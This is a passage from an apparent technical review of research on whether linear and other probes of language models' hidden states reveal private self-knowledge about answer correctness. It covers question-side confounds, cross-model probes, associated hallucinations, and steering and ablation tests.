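| Mintaka, types removed and domains separated | 0.7279 | 0.6162 | 0.1117 |
| Explain, original | 0.8468 | 0.6940 | 0.1528 |
| Explain, domains separated | 0.6855 | 0.6189 | 0.0666 |

These classifiers are small neural networks with three layers, so a linear probe's figures might be different.

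The subtraction relies on an assumption that the two kinds of information add up:

AUROC(question and model) ≈ AUROC(question) + AUROC(model)

This can't be literally true, because a useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, so two useless signals would add up to a perfect 1.0. The difference makes more sense as the amount that the hidden states add to what the question alone can predict, and Seo and colleagues describe it as a marginal contribution. But that amount depends on how well the question predicts errors, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

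In the earlier example of geography and sport questions, a probe that detected only the topic had an AUROC of 0.81. If the hidden states also contain a signal that identifies every right answer, a probe on them scores 1.0, and the subtraction leaves 0.19 for the model side. If the model were equally good at both topics, the topic-only probe would score 0.50, and the subtraction would leave 0.50 for the same signal.

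The table looks consistent with this. Separating the domains doubled the difference on ParaRel, more than halved it on Explain and barely changed it on Mintaka. The comparison doesn't test the assumption cleanly, because the regrouped test sets contain different questions and both classifiers were also tested on unfamiliar domains. Still, 0.06 is not a reliable measure of how much self-knowledge Llama's hidden states contain.

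The example shows how the method can understate the model's contribution. It can also overstate it, because sBERT may miss features of the question that a larger model would capture, such as how obscure a person is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a much larger embedding from OpenAI, and on TriviaQA it slightly outperformed their probe. Part of the difference that Seo and colleagues measure could therefore come from sBERT's limitations. The AQE is good evidence that a high score can come mostly from the question, as on ParaRel, but it doesn't show how much self-knowledge is left.

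Seo and colleagues also tested a signal that can carry little question-side information. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, which gives a single number. On the harder tests, where the domains were separated, this number did better than the classifier that reads thousands of hidden-state values, scoring 0.73 to 0.70 on ParaRel and 0.76 to 0.73 on Mintaka.

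### Reading another model's hidden states

For a fairer comparison, Ashuach and colleagues train probes on a different language model of about the same size, which should represent the question about as well as the target model does. If a probe on Llama's hidden states predicts Qwen's errors as well as a probe on Qwen's own, the result can be explained without assuming that Qwen has privileged knowledge.

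The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. Each of the first three was both a target and a source of hidden states for predicting the others. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, and the main results average the AUROC over those layers.

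On the full test sets, other models' hidden states generally predicted a model's errors as well as its own did. This held for all three target models in mathematics, and for Llama and Qwen in factual recall. Gemma's own states had a small lead in factual recall, but they also predicted the other models' errors well, so Gemma may just represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that this comparison could hide a private signal. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe on model B's states can therefore predict model A's errors by detecting whether B is about to answer correctly, even if that information is private to B.

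Here is an invented example with ten questions. Each probe gives a high score when it predicts that model A will be right.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Probe on A's states | Probe on B's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Japan | right | right | high | high |
| Author of *Hamlet* | right | right | high | high |
| Largest planet | right | right | high | high |
| Chemical symbol for gold | right | right | low | high |
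| Opening year of a village bridge | wrong | wrong | low | low |
| Goalkeeper in a 1931 cup final | wrong | wrong | low | low |
| Middle name of a minor poet | wrong | wrong | low | low |
| Runner-up in a 1974 chess open | wrong | wrong | high | low |
| Composer of an obscure Finnish opera | right | wrong | high | low |
| Architect of a Peruvian railway station | wrong | right | low | high |

The probe on A's states makes two mistakes, on the questions about gold and the chess open. The probe on B's states predicts only how B will do, and it also makes two mistakes about A, on the questions about the opera and the railway station. Both probes have an AUROC of 0.80 for predicting A's correctness, so someone who saw only those figures would conclude that A's states contain no information about A's correctness that B's states lack. But on the two questions where the models disagree, the probe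 on A's states ranks the answers correctly, while the probe on B's states ranks them in reverse.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. They deliberately didn't retrain the probes on this disagreement set, where A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe trained there on B's states could learn to invert B's signal, predicting success for A whenever B seems likely to fail. In the invented example, it would predict A's result correctly on both questions, again without any information about A. Training on the full set prevents this because A is usually right when B is.

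On the disagreement sets, the model's own states did better in all nine combinations of factual dataset and target model, and the differences were statistically significant. The paper describes the advantage as about 5%, which is the share of the remaining room for improvement:

share closed = (own − best external) / (1 − best external)

If the best external probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own probe has 0.525, the share is 0.025 / 0.5, or 5%. The gain in AUROC is therefore only about 0.02 or 0.03.

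The probes' absolute scores are also low, not much better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on questions where only private information would help. In an appendix, the team repeated the test with the larger Qwen3 32B as another source of hidden states. The three original models' lead was then between 0.015 and 0.034, and it was significant in seven of the nine combinations. The accompanying percentages imply AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own states. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging raised the largest lead to 0.081, but the models' own probes still scored below 0.6.

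The source of the lead is also somewhat uncertain. In the invented example, the probe on B's states does worse than chance because B's signal points the wrong way. If this happens to a lesser degree in real models, some of the lead comes from the external probe being misled, and the model's own probe needn't be very informative. Ashuach and colleagues reject the explanation that these questions are simply harder, because harder questions should hurt both probes equally and the external probes lost more. But the way the set is built would also hurt the external probes more. Even so, another model's signal can mislead only if it contains information about that model's own success. The result is good evidence that some private information exists, but weaker evidence that a probe can make much use of it.

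Mathematics showed no advantage even on the disagreement sets. On GSM1K the external probes usually did better, although those sets had only 142 to 216 questions. A plausible explanation is that the difficulty of a mathematical problem is mostly visible in the problem itself, whereas whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers, which also fits with a signal that comes from retrieving facts.

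In another experiment, the team reduced each question to its named entities and nouns, fed those to the model as "This text discusses…", and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes recovered 54% of the original probe's lead over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. On GSM1K's arithmetic problems they recovered none of it, since words like "savings account" don't make a sum easy or hard. On the factual datasets, famous names may mark questions that are easy for any model, or the hidden states may reflect how familiar this model is with the names, which would be model-side information.

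### Models trained to predict one another

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a similar comparison with far more powerful predictors. They fine-tuned whole language models to predict whether a named model would answer correctly, rather than training a probe on fixed hidden states. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Their best-known comparison is between Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always said "right" would have done just as well. The accuracies therefore reveal very little about self-knowledge. AUROC is more useful here:

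| Predictor | Qwen's correctness | Llama's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen is the better predictor in both columns, but its lead is 0.031 for its own answers and only 0.006 for Llama's. Averaged over the two targets, self-prediction is ahead by about 0.013. The same calculation gives about 0.009 for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These differences could easily be noise, but one would also expect differences about this small if models had a little private knowledge and agreed on most questions. Xiao and colleagues didn't separately test the questions on which the models disagreed.

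Knowledge of the subject mattered much more. When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen scored an AUROC of 0.875 on Llama's answers, while Llama scored only 0.788 on its own answers. Without fine-tuning, Mistral 7B scored 0.633 on its own answers and Qwen3 8B scored 0.844 on the same ones. A model that can answer a question correctly can check another model's answer to it without access to that model's internal state.

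The team then trained a single Qwen3 8B, which they call a generalized correctness model, on graded answers from eight models. On MMLU it beat eight separate predictors, each trained on one target, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. It also outperformed a copy of Qwen3 8B trained to predict only Qwen3 8B's correctness, by 0.867 to 0.835. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

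Part of this success probably comes from more data, because the general model was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each of the models it was compared with. Even so, much of what it learned applies to models in general. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the target model's name from the training prompts lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

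The general model transferred less well to new questions than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers on TriviaQA as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor. Correcting the probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar null result for predictions about behaviour rather than correctness. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data. The comparison with probes is weaker here, since a model's hidden states might hold information that fine-tuning doesn't teach it to report.

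### Two answers to the same question

Another way to rule out difficulty is to hold the question fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model worked through logic puzzles that gave facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Linear probes read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in attempts that had not stated an answer by then.

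On a first set of 599 puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. That looks like a large gain. But the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof reached 0.686 by themselves. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles and built up a stronger baseline:

| Information given to the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
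| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| The above and six features of the puzzle | 0.681 |
| The above and the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 |
| The above and the hidden states up to 48 tokens of reasoning | 0.758 |

The final step adds 0.049, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.089. The interval is wide because only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong. Six simple features account for most of what looked like a reading of the model, though the hidden states seem to add something.

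This is a strict test of self-knowledge. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may already contain information about whether the model can solve the puzzle, and including it in the baseline removes that information along with information about the puzzle's difficulty. The remaining signal is mostly about how this particular attempt is going.

Kirin tested that directly by comparing pairs of attempts at the same puzzle, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and puzzle features. Difficulty can't explain this result, because it is identical within a pair. This test can't be run on a probe that reads only the end of the question, because the hidden state there is the same for every attempt.

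However, the hidden states weren't necessary for the result. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the same 48 tokens picked the right attempt in 75% of the pairs. The probe's success was also concentrated in pairs where the wrong attempt later stated its answer sooner. The probe may have been detecting that an attempt was moving quickly toward an answer, which a reader could also notice from the text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe scored the right attempt higher in only 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with chance.

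### A track record or a reading of consistency

If a probe does read the model, we still need to know which property it reads. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Like Kadavath and colleagues, they retrained each model along with a linear output, so their results may not apply to a probe on a fixed model.

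They compare two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. Suppose there are four options and the model gives 97% to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A confidence score that follows consistency will be high for this answer, and one that follows accuracy will be close to zero.

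The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the team held out whole topics for testing. The confidence the models stated in words before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the trained score.

For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the score correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Many questions that the model reliably got wrong received high scores, and none received a score below 25%, the success rate of a random guess. On arithmetic, the score correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

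The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the training data included easy additions and harder multiplications. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were less like anything in the training data. When the team tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the score followed consistency there too. Across all the test questions, those farther from the nearest training questions tended to have scores closer to consistency and further from accuracy.

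Yax and colleagues interpret accuracy tracking as the model learning how well it does on certain kinds of question and applying that to similar ones, as an outside observer could. If so, the most impressive results come from the kind of question-side information that Seo and colleagues warn about. Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as a reading of the model's own state. Consistency tracking carries over to new subjects, but it can't identify errors that the model makes with confidence.

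The second interpretation needs a test that the study doesn't include. Another model might be able to predict from the question alone whether the target's answers will be consistent, just as models predict one another's errors. Without testing this, we can't tell how much of the consistency signal is private.

A probe may not be needed to measure consistency, because anyone who can see the probabilities of the options can calculate it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested how much hidden states add to a strong baseline that combines the output-side information available when a model answers. Adding them raised the AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions and by only 0.004 on open-ended ones. A probe can therefore perform very well when tested alone and still add almost nothing to what the model's output provides.

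## Whether the probe reads truth or recall

Even a probe that reads the model may be tracking recall rather than truth. The two usually coincide, because a model that retrieves a stored fact mostly gets it right. Cheang and colleagues looked for exceptions, where a model produces an error in the same way as it produces correct answers.

### How a model recalls a fact

Their account builds on a 2023 study by Mor Geva and colleagues of how models complete prompts like "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Recall takes three steps:

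1. The early layers enrich the hidden states at "Barack Obama" with attributes the model has learned about him.
2. The middle layers move this information to the last token of the prompt. They do this through attention, the mechanism that lets one token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens.
3. The late layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, such as "Honolulu".

None of these steps checks the result. If the training data link Obama strongly with Chicago, the first step may add Chicago too, and the last step may extract the wrong city. For the unknown Brenda Johnston there is little to extract, so "Portland" comes from elsewhere, perhaps from what usually follows "born in the city of".

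### Sorting errors by their source

Cheang and colleagues turned facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, into fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed 12,293 of them. For each wrong answer, the team blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

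They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities before blocking, Q the set after it, and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no tokens in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking moves their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.28. If it moves them only to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.03.

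The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it are "associated hallucinations", which depend heavily on the subject, as the answer "Chicago" depends on "Obama". The rest, such as "Portland", are "unassociated hallucinations". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The average is a strict cut-off. Suppose five correct answers have divergences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. An error at 0.35 would count as unassociated, even though it depends on the subject more than two of the correct answers do. So the true number of errors that arise like correct answers is probably higher than 1,406.

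The Obama example is only an illustration. The data cover fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, and leave out places because a city, a state and a country could all be correct answers.

Blocking attention also measures dependence on the person's name, which isn't quite the same as dependence on knowledge about them. A model could wrongly guess a Russian father from a Russian surname, and the error might count as associated. But if such guesses explained most associated errors, those errors should be at least as common for obscure people. Using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity, Cheang and colleagues found that Llama's answers about the least popular subjects were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. So most associated errors probably draw on something the model learned about the person.

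Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular. People who ask mostly about famous subjects will therefore see a larger share of associated errors, though unassociated errors were still the majority.

### What the detectors caught

The team trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested it on 200 of each. These are the average AUROCs for Llama over five random splits:

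| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector on the last token caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Checking whether several sampled answers agreed also worked less well for associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62, than for unassociated ones, with 0.84.

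A high score on an ordinary test set can hide this weakness. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a detector with the AUROCs in the third row would score roughly 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89 overall. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for a probe on Llama 3 8B and PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. PopQA may have a different mix of errors, but a probe can score 0.89 and still miss many associated errors.

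Luo and colleagues interpret their probes as reading truthfulness, which they think reaches the hidden states in two ways. They blocked attention from the question's key words and checked whether the probe's prediction flipped. Predictions that flipped tended to involve popular subjects and correct answers. Those that did not flip tended to involve obscure subjects and barely changed even when the team removed the whole question.

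These results fit recall at least as well. If blocking the question usually pushes the probe towards "wrong", the predictions that flip will mostly be changes from "right" to "wrong", and the answers the probe had judged right are naturally more accurate. A prediction that stays the same without the question is also unlikely to be a reading of truth, unless the answer restates the whole claim, because an answer like "Columbia" is only right or wrong in response to a question.

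### How much the labels built in

Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed errors as associated when blocking attention from the subject had a large effect, so strong attention from the subject to the last token was expected. They acknowledge this and offer two other interventions as independent checks. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the last token also had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and smaller effects on unassociated errors.

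The check at the subject is less independent than it seems, because the subject's hidden states can influence the last token only through attention. If cutting that connection changes the output a lot, corrupting the information that passes through it probably will too.

The size of the subject's hidden states is better evidence, because the labelling didn't use it. It was almost the same for associated errors and correct answers, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The popularity figures are also independent of the labelling.

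Cheang and colleagues also show that associated errors and correct answers overlap in the space of hidden states. They use the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when items lie much closer to their own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. At the last token, the coefficient against correct answers was 0.002 for associated errors and 0.40 for unassociated errors. But Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and correct answers about different people are spread widely across them. Two groups this spread out can have a coefficient near zero even if a linear probe could separate them well along a single direction.

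The low AUROCs for associated errors are harder to attribute to the labels. Choosing errors that depend strongly on the subject removes a cue that a recall detector would use, but the errors still differ from correct answers in truth. A strong truth signal in the states the detectors read should therefore still have separated the groups.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that controlled the associations directly. The team trained small models on biographies of 20,000 invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as their birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, linear probes and output-based detectors all got worse at detecting hallucinations. The same happened when the team trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented facts.

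This setup avoids the circularity, but at ρ = 0.9 a guess from the surname is right at least nine times in ten, so a model can reasonably make such guesses with confidence. The team's test on real questions avoids this complication. They measured how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap increased, the detectors performed worse on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. GPT-5's stated confidence and the consistency of its answers also rose with overlap. The problem therefore isn't limited to small models or fill-in-the-blank prompts, though overlap in Wikipedia is only a rough measure of what a model has learned to associate.

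### Training a model to refuse

If a model can't distinguish an associated error from a correct answer, it should be hard to train it to refuse only when it would make such an error. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on 1,000 errors of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 correct answers left as they were.

| Errors used in training | Refusals on unassociated errors | Refusals on associated errors |
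|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and about the same share, 29.5%, of those it had originally answered correctly. The training therefore taught it to detect missing knowledge, but apparently not to distinguish wrong recalled answers from correct ones.

The 33% is weaker evidence of a limit, because the team trained for one pass over 2,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights. A subtler distinction might need more training. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their invented people. As the surname associations became stronger, models trained to refuse questions about unknown people refused them less often, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

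### Whether there is a truth signal to find

In the first version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), Cheang and colleagues wrote that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states". The title of the July 2026 version claims only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

The weaker claim fits the data better. An AUROC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance, so the last token contains some information that separates associated errors from correct answers. Popularity and answer probability were no better than guessing, so neither explains the result by itself. The information could be a weak truth signal, or it could come from the type of question, if Llama makes more associated errors about, say, spouses than birth dates.

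The detectors may also have read the wrong token positions and layers. They read the prompt, before there was any answer to judge, and the detector on the last token used only the last layer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) found that the best probes were near the middle layers of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Reading middle layers after the answer, and testing associated errors separately, would be a much better way to check whether a truth signal exists.

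There is good evidence that a model's hidden states can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on PopQA. In a substantial share of failures, they could decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an internal measure indicates perfect knowledge of an answer, but the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

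Llama might therefore hold both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" when it answers "Chicago", but holding both wouldn't amount to a truth signal. Ruscio and Thompson compared each answer with up to eight answers to other questions of the same type, and counted it as decodable if it scored highest. Honolulu could pass because it is more closely linked to Obama than Lima or Oslo is, even if nothing in the model favours it over Chicago.

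Probes can also be tested on errors that a model makes repeatedly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 different ways. They reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Among uncertainty-based detectors, those that used internal states were best at finding these errors.

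That doesn't necessarily contradict Cheang and colleagues, because a persistent error need not be an associated one. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston will also fail however anyone phrases the question. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share of errors in the persistent group fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Most of the persistent errors therefore probably came from missing knowledge, and Cheang and colleagues' detectors also found errors of that kind easily.

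Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied errors in calculations from company filings, with the relevant numbers given in the prompt. On answers that a model repeated in all eight extra samples, linear probes detected errors with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77 across three models, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output-based signal. Probes can therefore detect some errors that consistency misses. But a probe that read only the prompt recovered most of this advantage, which suggests that much of the signal concerned which calculations tend to go wrong. In a pilot covering all answers, a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised network scored about 0.63.

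### Truth or the model's own verdict

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove such cues from the question and answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was appropriate. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones got "True", and the rest got "False", so neither the answer nor the added word alone could predict the label.

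A non-linear probe can still combine answer length with the word "True" or "False". If short answers are more often right, "True" will tend to be appropriate for short answers and "False" for long ones, and the probe can learn this without any truth signal. A linear probe can't compute this combination, so it succeeds only if the model has already computed something like it. The best linear probes scored 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.69 to 0.76 for the non-linear ones. The linear probes' scores are therefore better evidence that the models assess their answers, although a model that confidently recalled "Chicago" might also represent "True" as appropriate.

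*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether probes track the correctness of an answer or the model's own judgement of it. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether their answers were correct. Lu kept the confident judgements and compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. The rejected right answers should score higher than the endorsed wrong ones if the probe tracks correctness, and lower if it tracks the model's judgement.

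Lu's first probe, like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, was a difference between two averages. Lu trained it on mathematics and tested it on films, and vice versa. It scored the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87. Although its training labels recorded only whether answers were right, its scores on these cases followed the model's verdict.

Lu then gave endorsed and rejected answers equal weight when averaging, to isolate a direction for correctness. That direction still ranked the answers the wrong way round in all eight tests, with AUROCs for correctness of 0.17 to 0.44. This looks like strong evidence against a truth signal, but Lu's own model of the hidden states allows another explanation. Let t be the direction for correctness and e the direction for endorsement, each with a length that reflects its strength. Leaving out terms that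 cancel, a rejected right answer has the hidden state t − e and an endorsed wrong answer has −t + e. Scoring both along t gives a difference of

t·(t − e) − t·(−t + e) = 2(t·t − t·e)

This is negative whenever t·e is larger than t·t, which happens if the two directions overlap and endorsement is much stronger. The ranking can therefore be backwards even though t isn't zero. A probe that used only the part of t orthogonal to e would rank these answers correctly, provided that part isn't zero. Lu didn't test such probes.

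Lu's results also suggest that correctness probes detect something broader than recall. The pattern held between film trivia and mathematics, and solving a mathematics problem usually takes more than retrieving a fact. Strong recall may be just one of several things that lead a model to endorse an answer, and a probe trained on right and wrong answers could be detecting that endorsement, whatever led to it.

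## Whether the model acts on what the probe reads

Lu's probes followed the model's verdict, but they may have been detecting something that accompanies the verdict without influencing it. High accuracy can't rule this out. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, both usually high before right answers and low before wrong ones. If the later layers use only the second entry, a probe on the first will still predict errors well, even though changing that entry would not affect what the model writes.

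### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change the hidden state along it and see what the model does. Steering adds the direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction, and α sets how far to push and which way. Ablation removes the direction, assuming v has length 1:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If h = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (2.8, 0.6) and ablation gives (0, 0.6). A later layer that uses only the second entry gets 0.6 either way.

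If steering changes the output, the later layers respond to that direction. They may not respond to the differences that normally occur along it, because strong steering can create hidden states that never arise in ordinary use. The direction may also only overlap with the one the model uses. If a later layer computes r·h from the hidden state h, adding αv to h changes the result by α(r·v), which is zero only when v and r are perpendicular. Steering along random directions of the same length is therefore a useful control. If steering does nothing, the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, token or strength.

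Ablation comes closer to testing whether the model ordinarily uses what the probe reads, but it may have no effect if the model holds the same information elsewhere. For example, if a later layer takes the larger of two entries and both are 1, setting one to 0 doesn't change the result, even though the layer reads both.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* used probes at the line break after an answer to predict whether Gemma 3 27B would approve the answer. To test whether that position matters, the researchers used two methods that act on a token's whole hidden state. Activation patching damages the input, then restores the original hidden state at one token and layer. Mean ablation replaces a hidden state with an average one.

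They measured error detection with d′, which compares how often the model approves right and wrong answers:

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If the model approves right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. These are the results on 1,000 trivia questions:

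| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Answer tokens corrupted | 0.09 |
| Answer corrupted, last answer token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Answer corrupted, line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Last answer token averaged at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Last answer token and line break averaged at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the line break recovered about 74% of the lost ability. But mean-ablating the line break alone changed d′ by at most 0.06 at any layer, and its contribution appeared only when the researchers also disrupted the last answer token. The single ablation would have wrongly suggested that the model ignores the line break. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

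These experiments are good evidence that Gemma uses information stored at the line break. They are weaker evidence that it uses what the probe reads, because they replaced the whole hidden state and the probe reads only one direction in that state. The restored state might also carry the answer itself, which later layers could then assess from scratch.

### Accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared probes' predictions of models' accuracy with the confidence the models stated. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In separate prompts, they asked the model to answer a question and to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could answer correctly.

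They trained a ridge regression on hidden states from the first prompt to predict the share of 50 attempts that were right. A ridge regression is a linear probe that predicts a number and is penalised for large weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares. A second ridge regression predicted the confidence that the model stated in response to the other prompt. The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

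Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have well-calibrated information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state a confidence. The near-zero cosine between the two probes' directions is weak support for this, since random directions would also give a cosine near zero. A stronger test removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its explained variance. When the ten best directions for confidence were removed instead, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. So the two quantities can be read from mostly separate parts of the hidden state, but these results don't show what later layers do with either.

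The cosine also depends on how one estimates the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages, the cosine was as high as +0.26 with the confidence prompt and as low as −0.63 with a joint prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They call the reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But the joint prompt asks for the rating first, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the instruction to solve the problem.

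They then steered the model's stated confidence along a direction in its hidden states. To compute the direction, they gave the model each question with 11 instructions, most of which asked for more or less caution. They averaged the hidden states where the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average for those below 25%. On TriviaQA, steering moved Llama's average stated confidence from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%, but moved Qwen's only between 46% and 68%. A direction computed from mathematics problems also steered stated confidence on other kinds of questions.

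The confidence levels are less reliable than the direction in which steering changes them. Without steering, Llama's confidence on TriviaQA was 48% in one experiment and 24% in another.

Steering shows that this direction affects the confidence number a model states. But each difference used to compute it compares the same question under different instructions, so the direction mainly captures how the model follows requests to be cautious or bold. The model may arrive at its confidence differently when nobody tells it what tone to take. Miao and Ungar also steered only along the confidence direction, so we still don't know whether the models ignore the accuracy direction.

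Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and chose the steering strength that would make the model state roughly that number. Expected calibration error fell from 15 to 4 percentage points in Llama, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 36 to 11 in Qwen. This is a large practical improvement, but the estimate comes from a probe trained on graded attempts, and steering only makes the model state it. Printing the probe's prediction beside the answer would give the user much the same information.

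### Errors the model carries forward

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used probes to detect whether a model is working from a wrong number. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

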